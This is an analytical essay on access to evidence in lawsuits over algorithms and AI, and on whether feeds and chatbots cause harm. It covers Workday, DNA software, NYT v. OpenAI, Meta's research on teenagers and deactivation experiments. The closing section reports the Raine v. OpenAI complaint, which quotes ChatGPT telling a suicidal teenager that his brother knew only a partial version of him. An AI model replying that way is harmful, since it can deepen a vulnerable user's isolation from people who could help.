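The FTC could order nine companies to describe their algorithms without accusing any of them of breaking the law. But someone who sues a company must persuade a judge that its records matter to the case before she can see them, and the facts that would persuade the judge are often in those records. Cen and colleagues, who reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, call this a "Catch-22". The company replies to the claimant's request by saying she hasn't shown why she needs access, and if the judge agrees, she never sees the records.

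Some claimants get around this problem with evidence from outside the company. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applications, rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He couldn't examine the software, but one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 the judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made his allegation plausible, and let the main claims proceed. Mobley would have had less evidence if the software had held its rejections until office hours.

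Mobley's lawyers met this problem again in discovery, when they asked for the data Workday had used to check its matching tool for bias. Workday answered that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical bias testing of the same tool, but the court accepted the company's answer.

### Seven advantages

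Cen and colleagues list seven things that a company usually has and a claimant usually lacks:

| Advantage | What it lets the company do |
|---|---|
| Model | Run the system on new inputs |
| Data | See what the system learned from |
| Documentation | Find out who chose a design, and why |
| Logs | Look up what the system did in a particular case |
| Expertise | Ask precise questions and recognise a misleading answer |
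| Computing power | Retrain a model or run thousands of tests |
| Infrastructure | Use tools built for examining the system |

Google's debugging tool, which shows why one search result outscored another, is an example of infrastructure. A claimant who has no expert or nowhere to run the software can make little use of the model or the data, the two things debates about access tend to focus on.

One kind of access can sometimes replace another. In the Trivago case, the regulator's expert estimated the algorithm's weights from its results before he had access to them. A company that doesn't want to reveal its code could let an expert run test inputs and compare the outputs with the company's logs.

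Claimants can be offered data that doesn't help them test their claim. Workday offered Mobley's lawyers the data from which its software had learned to recognise skills. The lawyers wanted records of who had applied, how the software had scored them and who had advanced, because only those records could show whether the software rejected older applicants more often. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers told the lawyers to ask Workday.

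Even source code may not be enough without the right data. Teachers in Houston sued over EVAAS, a program that rated them by their pupils' test results. Their expert saw part of the code but could not reproduce any score, because each one depended on the results of other teachers and pupils across the state.

### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for disputes about access. The judge first compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the claimant could already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

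The second step compares the request with the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of her claim. In a hiring case, that might mean running test applications, learning how the employer uses the software and seeing an anonymised sample of real applications. The request passes if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

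The benefit is the amount the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access herself. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. A request for the minimum always passes because the two sides of the formula are then equal.

In the last step, the company can propose an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment. It must serve the claimant's purpose equally well and not lower the ratio. A company that values secrecy most could also withhold the material and let the judge or jury draw an unfavourable conclusion.

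The test makes claimants explain what they are trying to prove, and it does not let a company end the argument by saying "trade secret". The formula has a weakness, though, which some invented figures for a hiring case reveal:

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum access | $200,000 | 1% of $2 million = $20,000 | 10 |
| Logs of all applicants' scores | $600,000 | 2% of $2 million = $40,000 | 15 |
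| Source code | $500,000 | 5% of $2 million = $100,000 | 5 |
| The trained model | $50 million | 5% of $50 million = $2.5 million | 20 |

The logs pass and the code fails, which seems reasonable. But the trained model passes most easily, because it would be so expensive to recreate. Cen and colleagues expect requests for a model's weights to usually fail, and they rely on the third step to correct the inflated benefit. Measuring benefit by how much the access would help prove the claim would make more sense, but they reject that measure because nobody can know the answer in advance, which is the original problem. The first step has a similar difficulty, because the judge must predict what the company's records could prove before any outsider has read them.

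### Twenty-one refusals

TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, estimates how much more probable a sample is if a suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which defendants had sought its source code, and courts refused to order its release in 21.

In 2015, a California appeals court refused to order the release of a DNA program's source code, partly because patents and published articles already described its method. But a description of the method can't reveal mistakes in the code. An audit of FST, another DNA program, later found that the code excluded some data in a harmful way that the documentation didn't mention. The audit was possible only because a federal judge ordered the release of FST's code in 2016.

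Defence lawyers in New Jersey then used the FST audit to argue for access to TrueAllele. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, to provide the code under a protective order, which limits who can see material and what they can do with it. The court noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than any the studies had tested. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, provided the expert worked under video surveillance, took notes by hand and accepted an automatic $1 million liability. The court found that these terms would make meaningful review impossible.

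All three courts that granted access had heard arguments about errors in comparable software. The defendants therefore avoided the circular problem of needing the code to justify access to it by relying on another program's code, which they would not have had without the 2016 order. The 21 refusals overstate how often judges considered the question independently, because the New Jersey court found that earlier rulings had uncritically relied on the same evidence from the developer. None of this proves that TrueAllele contains a similar error.

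### Dismissal before discovery

Section 230 can end a case before the claimant is entitled to demand evidence. *Gonzalez v. Google* concerned YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. A commentator cited by Cen and colleagues noted that the parties' only factual evidence of how the recommendations worked was a screenshot of YouTube search results.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held, without a technical examination of Facebook's system, that its algorithms used "objective factors applicable to any content, whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". This may be literally true, but a factor that applies to every post can still favor some posts over others. A high weight on comments, for example, can move an argument above a holiday photo.

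Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, died in December 2021. She alleges that the For You feed recommended videos of a dangerous challenge, which Nylah then attempted. A federal judge dismissed the case under Section 230 in 2022. The Third Circuit appeals court revived it in August 2024, holding that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. Discovery still had not begun when Cen and colleagues completed their paper in 2026.

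### The New York Times and OpenAI

Records may no longer exist by the time a lawsuit reaches discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The case is about copyright, but it has also involved disputes over logs and deleted data, which could arise with any AI system.

OpenAI kept possession of its training data and let the publishers search it in a controlled environment, or sandbox. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching by 14 November 2024, when their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed mishandling of the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the results could no longer reliably show where OpenAI had used the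 publishers' articles.

The two sides eventually agreed to search for the publishers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words. The search is practical, but changing every sixth word of an article would prevent a match.

The publishers suing OpenAI learned in November 2024 that the company had not been preserving ChatGPT's output for the case. On 13 May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect such conversations. A challenge to the order failed in June, and most of the obligation ended by agreement that September.

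In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. If the logs are a random sample and one conversation in 100,000 reproduces a newspaper article, they should include about 200 examples. A sample of that size could show how common copying is without exposing everyone's conversations. But it can't include logs that OpenAI had already deleted, and people may have been especially likely to delete conversations they didn't want others to see.

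On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported their claim that an OpenAI employee's recent testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements. If the allegations are true, much of the publishers' work in the sandbox was unnecessary. By 2 November they were waiting for the judge to decide whether either side could win without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The case then covered 10.8 million works.

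Claimants also depend on how thoroughly a company searches its own files. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors are suing over the books Meta used to train its AI models. Meta's witness testified that the company had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded, but logs of downloads by a former employee emerged in April 2025. The authors learned of another database Meta had not searched only because a document they had received linked to it. By the time the court ordered more searches that November, the judge had already ruled for Meta on the main copyright question.

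Figures that a company compiles for a lawsuit may also need checking. State attorneys general argued that Meta had skewed downward its data on time spent on Instagram and Facebook. In February 2026, a federal judge ordered Meta to update the figures (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*).

### Lawyers' advice about research

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of court, so people can speak frankly to their lawyers. It has a "crime-fraud" exception for advice a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Courts have disagreed about whether this exception covers advice Meta's lawyers gave about its research on teenagers.

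In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, held that the exception to attorney-client privilege applied to four documents from 2022 and 2023, MLex's *Meta can't use privilege to hide documents, DC judge says* (2025) reported. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported her finding that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of studies to reduce the company's legal liability. Meta called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) noted that Williams did not decide whether employees had followed the advice, so her finding does not establish that Meta altered a study.

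Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of trying to recharacterise the communications by "sleight of hand" (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). About a week later, a federal judge in California reached the opposite result, finding that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*).

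A federal magistrate judge again rejected the privilege exception in June but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Those versions may be more useful than the lawyers' emails would have been. If a warning appears in one version but not the next, an investigator doesn't need to read any legal advice to see that someone removed it.

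The Washington ruling also survived Meta's challenge. On 16 July the District's Court of Appeals declined to overturn it because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to *Case Updates* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported the challenge. That standard is very demanding, so the court did not necessarily think Williams was right.

In August, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, but she also questioned whether the testimony was relevant (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026). Meta settled with the states five days later.

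A judge can sometimes settle a privilege dispute by reading the document in private, as one did in the Kadrey case, according to the *Discovery Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The claimant then doesn't need to know what the document contains. This works for a memo or an email, but a judge can't read a trained model the same way.

Companies can extend legal privilege to much of their research by having lawyers direct it. Workday claims protection for bias audits that its in-house lawyers ordered, and for the underlying data, because lawyers chose which fields to include. It also says it no longer has access to that dataset.

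Companies may avoid doing the research at all. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) points out that a company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knows about or could foresee, which gives it a reason not to look. Idaho's health department had never tested the accuracy of a tool that set disabled people's care budgets, and its lawyers then advised it to halt any testing while those people were suing. The court ordered the department to disclose almost everything else about the tool, but there were no accuracy results to disclose.

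### Sealing and settlement

Evidence can reach a claimant's lawyers and stay hidden from everyone else. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) described newly public records in September 2026, nearly three years into the Times case. In one, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". This is strong evidence of what a senior executive thought, though it doesn't measure how many readers the publishers lost. Other publishers could not have quoted the record while it was sealed. The public knows some of TikTok's internal findings only because Kentucky's redactions failed.

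Settlements often stop an investigation before it can explain what went wrong. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud without any human review. The state's auditor later examined more than 22,000 of the system's fraud decisions and found that 93% involved no fraud. Three lawsuits over MiDAS all ended in settlements. In one, about 3,000 people shared $20 million, and in another the state agreed to suspend automated fraud decisions. The claimants got good results but never obtained full access to the system, so the reasons for its errors are much less well documented than its error rate.

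Cen and colleagues found that companies and agencies often settled after courts made them disclose clear flaws. Judges may therefore be especially unlikely to make findings on the most damaging evidence. But a settlement can also provide new access. Meta's gave an independent auditor the power to examine the company's records.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist some requests. A rival that learned a search engine's thresholds could copy years of work, and a court could not undo the disclosure. Protective orders reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the Houston case, the judge suggested keeping the trade secrets protected and overturning the policy of using secret algorithms to make high-stakes employment decisions. That could work for other government decisions, but it wouldn't help someone trying to prove that a private company's feed had harmed her.

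Disclosure can also help people manipulate a system. If spammers knew that a feed hid posts after four reports, they could abandon each account after three. The danger is much greater when a company publishes its rules than when one expert reads them under a protective order. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that people who are refused a job or a loan be allowed to test the system with altered versions of their application, without suing. A limit of 50 tests would make it hard for one person to map the whole system, though a group could pool its results. For fraud detection, Stewart would send requests through licensed representatives. Recommendation feeds would have to publish only aggregate information, so the proposal would do little for a parent asking why a feed chose particular videos.

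The privacy objection in the Times case had merit because ChatGPT's users were not parties to the lawsuit and some had deleted their conversations. A user might accept OpenAI's use of conversations to train its models and still not want a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

Judges find it harder to assess how much work it would take to produce the evidence. In one of the MiDAS cases, the state agency proposed opening each person's record on screen, printing every page and scanning it. The lawyers who wanted the records said a single database query could extract them. The judge could not tell who was right without hearing from technical staff, but held that the agency could not use its control of the data to insist on the most burdensome method. Claimants can make excessive demands too. By OpenAI's count, the publishers in the Times case asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements,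 which would take one person almost 160 years without a break at ten seconds each.

### Winning with and without access

Stewart also tried to measure how access to evidence about the system relates to success, using 168 cases from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, claimants won 101 of the 109 in which they had full or partial access (93%) and 1 of the 11 in which they had none (9%). The paper's list of cases gives slightly different totals, 94 of 101 and 1 of 14, but similar percentages.

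Judges may grant access more often when a claim is already strong, so the difference between win rates of 9% without access and 93% with it doesn't show how much access improves a claimant's chance of winning. Suppose 100 strong claims and 100 weak ones reach court, and access has no effect on who wins. Strong claims win 95% of the time and weak ones 5%. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, claimants will still win 86 of the 100 cases with access and only 14 of the 100 without. Stewart acknowledges this problem and several others. For example, lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, and claimants may drop a case when the evidence reveals nothing wrong.

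Stewart's definition of access adds to the problem. Stewart counted a borderline case as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. The successes include Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring tool after an internal audit, though the list mentions no outside claimant in that case. The failures without access include three cases in which courts sent ride-hailing drivers to arbitration. Those drivers might have lost in court even with the source code.

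Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. This shows consistency but can't reveal a mistake made both times. The list records that the defence in *People v. Wakefield* obtained FST's code, but Cen and colleagues describe it as a TrueAllele case in which New York's highest court ruled that questioning the program's developer was enough without the code. Stewart also names three cases that claimants lost despite having access, but the list records no access in any of them.

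Stewart's most consequential error is coding six lawsuits against online platforms, including Gonzalez and Force, as having full access. By the paper's definition, full access requires the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. A screenshot of search results provides far less. Gonzalez and Force suggest that Section 230 kept claimants from examining the algorithm, but Stewart uses the six cases to argue that claimants can examine an algorithm thoroughly and still lose because of Section 230.

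Moving all six cases to the group without access would change the published totals to 101 wins in 103 cases with access and 1 in 17 without. The gap would grow, but there would no longer be evidence that immunity defeats claimants even after full access. The totals would still support the more modest finding that, in the cases Stewart collected, people rarely won while the system remained closed to them. The one exception was a case in which Californians locked out of their unemployment benefits won through public outcry and pressure from legislators.

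## Whether the evidence shows that the algorithm caused harm

Getting a company's records does not settle whether its software harmed anyone. The claim that Instagram's algorithm harmed Kaley G.M., who won the first Los Angeles trial, has three parts. Instagram must be capable of harming young people, which lawyers call general causation. It must have harmed her in particular, which they call individual or specific causation. And the ranking must have caused the harm, rather than the posts themselves, the app's other features or her troubles at home.

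### What the courts had to decide

Before that trial, the companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), she explained that such an expert only has to offer evidence that a product can cause a type of harm in the population or some part of it. The product need not be the only possible cause, and whether it harmed a given plaintiff is for other experts and the jury to address. Kuhl compared this to a woman becoming depressed after her employer wrongly fires her during her divorce, where jurors have to decide how much of the depression to blame on the employer.

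A statistic about a population may not settle whether a particular person was harmed. The school districts' brief in the federal litigation, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), cites a finding that teenagers who spent three to six hours a day on social media had a 60% higher risk of "internalizing problems", such as anxiety and depression. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 lighter users develop these problems, and 160 in every 1,000 heavier users do. Even if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 60 of the 160 cases, or 38%. So if we knew only that a girl was a heavy user and had become ill, we should conclude that she would probably have become ill anyway. For more than six hours a day, the brief cites a 78% higher risk, which raises the share to 44%.

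This arithmetic leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but less severely, although the legal tests do cover them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied Kentucky's version of the "substantial factor" test to the Breathitt school district. That test does not require the defendant's conduct to be the main cause. Jurors can infer causation from circumstantial evidence if it points to a probable cause and not just a possible one.

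The Los Angeles jury's findings and the coroner's finding on Molly Russell's death each concern one person. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram", and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contained the same questions about YouTube. Neither form had a question about which feature jurors blamed. The coroner found that online material contributed to Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". The coroner named the material she viewed as the contributing cause and, as The Independent reported, described her as "already suffering with a depressive illness".

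The federal cases would have revealed even less about ranking. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred the school districts from treating the "use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement" as a design defect. The districts could still sue over problems such as weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, and could argue that the companies had failed to warn of the risk of addiction. The states' claims about harmful features covered only appearance-altering filters, tools for limiting time and Instagram's multiple-accounts function, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that June ruling, she left a jury to decide whether Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive, but the states settled two months later.

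Kuhl told the companies that jurors would have to separate harm caused by negligent design from harm caused by publishing other people's posts, which "may not be an easy task". This is especially hard with ranking, because ranking affects people mainly by changing which posts they see. The same formula could fill one girl's feed with cookery posts and another's with posts about self-harm. An easier question to answer is what would have happened to the second girl if the system had ordered the same available posts differently.

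Kuhl also noted that many studies had linked social media use to poor health regardless of what young people were viewing. She took this as a sign that the platforms' design caused the harm. That inference is weak, because if a quarter of users saw harmful posts and became unhappy while the rest were unaffected, a study that didn't record which posts users saw would still find a link between use and unhappiness. But she was deciding only whether jurors could hear the experts, not whether the experts were right.

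Lawyers on the companies' side object that the experts never reliably tied the alleged harm to particular features. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), which offers advice to defence lawyers, says that the federal court should have examined this more closely before admitting much of the testimony. The objection is partisan but has some force. The companies also had experts barred in March 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers ruled that they could not present testimony that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

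### Project Mercury

Most of the research in these disputes is correlational, so it cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more social media. In late 2019 Meta designed a randomised experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, on its own apps.

According to the school districts' brief, Meta planned to ask some randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as normal. It hired the survey company Nielsen and intended to combine surveys with records from the two apps and from people's phones. Staff thought the design was much better than outside research, and described it in one document as "one of our first causal approaches" to Facebook's effect on people's lives.

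The known result comes from pilot tests described in internal slides in September 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. It also does not say that any participants were teenagers, and the reported result is for Facebook, not Instagram.

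Meta then stopped the project, saying internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. But Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible" to blame the whole effect on that narrative, and another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company.

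Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a fuller defence when the brief became public in November 2025. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said that Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects" and had first run a pilot to test whether it could. He said the pilot failed to do so and showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better once they stopped using it.

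People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, whereas a drug trial can use a placebo to keep patients from knowing whether they got the drug. This is a real problem because the outcomes were feelings that participants reported themselves. Someone who had read that Facebook makes people miserable might well report a better week without it.

But people may also think Facebook is bad for them because it has made them feel bad. Stone's description fits that explanation just as well. To tell these explanations apart, Meta would have needed a comparison group with similar expectations, or an outcome that depends less on opinion. His objection makes the pilot inconclusive. That gave Meta a fair reason to redesign the study but little reason to withhold the result, which it could have published with the objection attached.

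The school districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked the company whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No." The pilot alone doesn't show that this answer was false, because it apparently didn't examine teenage girls separately. But Meta had noted in a 2019 document that young people openly blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression, and it didn't mention this in its answer.

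### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In the same month as the Mercury slides, Meta's researchers and outside academics began a much larger experiment of the same kind, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. This counts somewhat against the idea that Meta didn't want to know, although the project was mainly about politics.

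The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. It offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only. Everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, and the team combined the answers into an index.

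The comparison group also left for a week, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. This only partly addresses Stone's objection, because people who had been away for six weeks still knew how long they had been away when they answered.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
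| Improvement in the index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started in the middle | Above 52.4% of people | Above 51.6% |
| Compared with an average psychological treatment (0.27) | 22% | 15% |
| Reduction in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of that time that went to other apps | About three-quarters | All of it |

These effects are small. Averaged across both apps and all three feelings, they are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the usual standard once the researchers allowed for the 61 outcomes they had tested.

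Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram produced an improvement of 0.111, more than twice that of any other group. One would expect this pattern from the lawsuits, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. Less expectedly, given the lawsuits, people over 35 benefited more than younger people from leaving Facebook.

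The last row of the table shows that people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment compared Instagram with its rivals rather than with life offline. If all of these apps made people equally unhappy, switching from Instagram to the others would not change how people felt.

A simple experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06, a very large number for a pilot. If Meta's Mercury pilot had a few hundred, an improvement big enough to notice was either much larger than the one Allcott and colleagues found or partly due to chance or expectation. Allcott and colleagues list seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The smallest effect, 0.02, came from a one-week study of 151 people, far too few to distinguish an effect of that size from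 zero.

Another of the seven, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), studied 2,844 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and had some of them leave Facebook for four weeks. It is probably the experiment that a Meta data scientist cited in an internal note in December 2020 as evidence that a month's break from Facebook improved well-being.

Deactivation is evidence about a whole app. It removes the ranking, but also friends' messages in the feed, advertisements, like counts and everything else.

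### Changing the feed

To study ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change what the feed shows them. The 2020 project with Meta also did this by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the election campaign. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Two companion studies had similar results, judging by their titles in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Reshares amplified political news without detectably affecting beliefs, and like-minded sources on Facebook were "prevalent but not polarizing".

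Outside researchers have criticised this work because Meta changed its ranking while the experiments were running. One likely example is the cut in the angry reaction's weight, which Facebook scheduled for about a month before the vote. If such changes made the ordinary feed milder, it would have differed less from the chronological one, and the experiment would have understated the algorithm's usual effect.

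*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests another reason for caution. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. Effects are again in standard deviations.

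| | Turned on (1,206 users in the comparison) | Turned off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. This would explain why turning it off changed so little. It might also explain the 2020 result, because most of Meta's users had already spent years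 with an algorithmic feed, and turning it off for a few months could not show its earlier effects on them.

Gauthier and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of the order of posts. Independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in X's feed. This affected how much people disliked the other party. The experiment is good evidence that ranking can change feelings, but the researchers tested their own ranking rule, not one that X used.

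None of these feed experiments measured how ranking affects teenagers' mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits. The X study's result on adults' well-being is only mildly reassuring, because its estimates for people who turned the algorithm on had margins of error of roughly 0.08 to 0.11. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook.

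The outside experiments support much of what the companies wrote in their documents about how feeds behave. Facebook chose its 2018 weights to increase interaction, and the experiments found that algorithmic feeds increase engagement. Facebook's tests showed that a ranking change could reduce false content, and the experiments confirm that ranking affects what people see.

They fit less well with the documents' claims about politics. Parties in several countries told Facebook's researchers that the 2018 change had pushed them towards negative posts, yet the 2020 experiment found no effect on users' attitudes. Both could be true, because the experiment changed the feeds of individual users while politicians kept writing posts to suit the algorithm that everyone else still had. Someone with a chronological feed would still have seen the angrier posts. Deactivation studies have a similar limit.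 A teenager who quits Instagram by herself may miss her friends' plans, but if they all quit together, they would make plans somewhere else.

### Small averages and severe harm

An average improvement of 0.06 is compatible with very different stories about individuals. All three of these invented patterns produce it:

| Pattern | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Everyone feels very slightly better | 100% × 0.06 |
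| 3% feel enormously better and nobody else changes | 3% × 2 |
| 10% feel much better and 9% feel worse | 10% × 1.5 − 9% × 1 |

If the 3% pattern were right, Facebook would be doing serious harm to many people. Mark Zuckerberg made the same point about scale when lawyers questioned him about Meta's estimate that 3.1% of American Facebook users had severe problematic use: "3 percent of billions of people is a lot of people." But if everyone felt very slightly better, the average would be the same and nobody would have suffered severe harm. A small average therefore neither refutes nor supports a family's claim that an app made their daughter ill.

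Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing groups. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between people who were happier at the start and those who were less happy. If the 3% had all come from the unhappier half of the Facebook sample, that half would have improved by 0.12 on average and the other half not at all. An experiment of this size would probably have detected that gap. This is some evidence against severe harm concentrated among adults who were already unhappy.

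The experiment is much weaker evidence about the people in the lawsuits. It excluded anyone under 18, and fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed it. People who felt unable to give up the app would have been especially likely to refuse. Serious illness is also too rare to study this way. If a disorder affects one person in 1,000 each year, only about four of the 35,442 participants would develop it in six weeks.

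In one Meta survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17, 6% of those who said they had wanted to kill themselves said the feeling started on Instagram. These answers depend on memory, and a feeling can start while someone is using an app without the app having caused it. Meta could have asked those teenagers for permission to check its logs and see what Instagram had shown them in the days before.

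## Chatbot cases and the use of conversation logs

Only Meta could have checked what Instagram had shown the teenagers in its survey. By contrast, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself on 11 April 2025, searched his devices and found what ChatGPT had written to him. That August they sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, relies heavily on about seven months of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT.

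### What a chat log can prove

When a feed's log lists a video, an investigator still has to find out whether the user watched it. A chat log contains the text of each message and reply, and the user's next message often shows that he had read the last reply. The Raines' lawyers could count individual words in the chat logs, whereas Molly Russell's lawyers could never count everything she had seen on Instagram.

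A chat log also preserves what a person wrote about his state of mind. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The log shows that Adam received this reply, but not whether it made him confide less in his brother.

The reasons for a reply are much harder to recover. A language model builds its reply one piece at a time, calculating how likely each possible next piece is from all the text it has received, some of which never appears on the user's screen.

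| What shapes a reply | Does the user's copy of the chat show it? |
|---|---|
| Earlier messages, images and replies in the conversation | Yes, unless the user deleted them |
| "Memories" that the software saved from other chats | Not reliably, and they change over time |
| System instructions, which the company adds to every conversation | No |
| Version of the model | Usually only a name, which can cover several versions |
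| Random choice among likely words | No |

The company may still have some of the missing material. But the court in the New York Times case did not order it to keep ChatGPT's output logs until a month after Adam's death. Wang (2025) declined to reconsider that order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*.

### Counting messages

In *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages and images for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Anyone with the full transcripts could easily check the word counts.

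The gap between Adam's 213 mentions of suicide and ChatGPT's 1,275 is less meaningful than it appears, because ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer and a reply that names a suicide hotline counts as a mention. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's total could include some of those replies.

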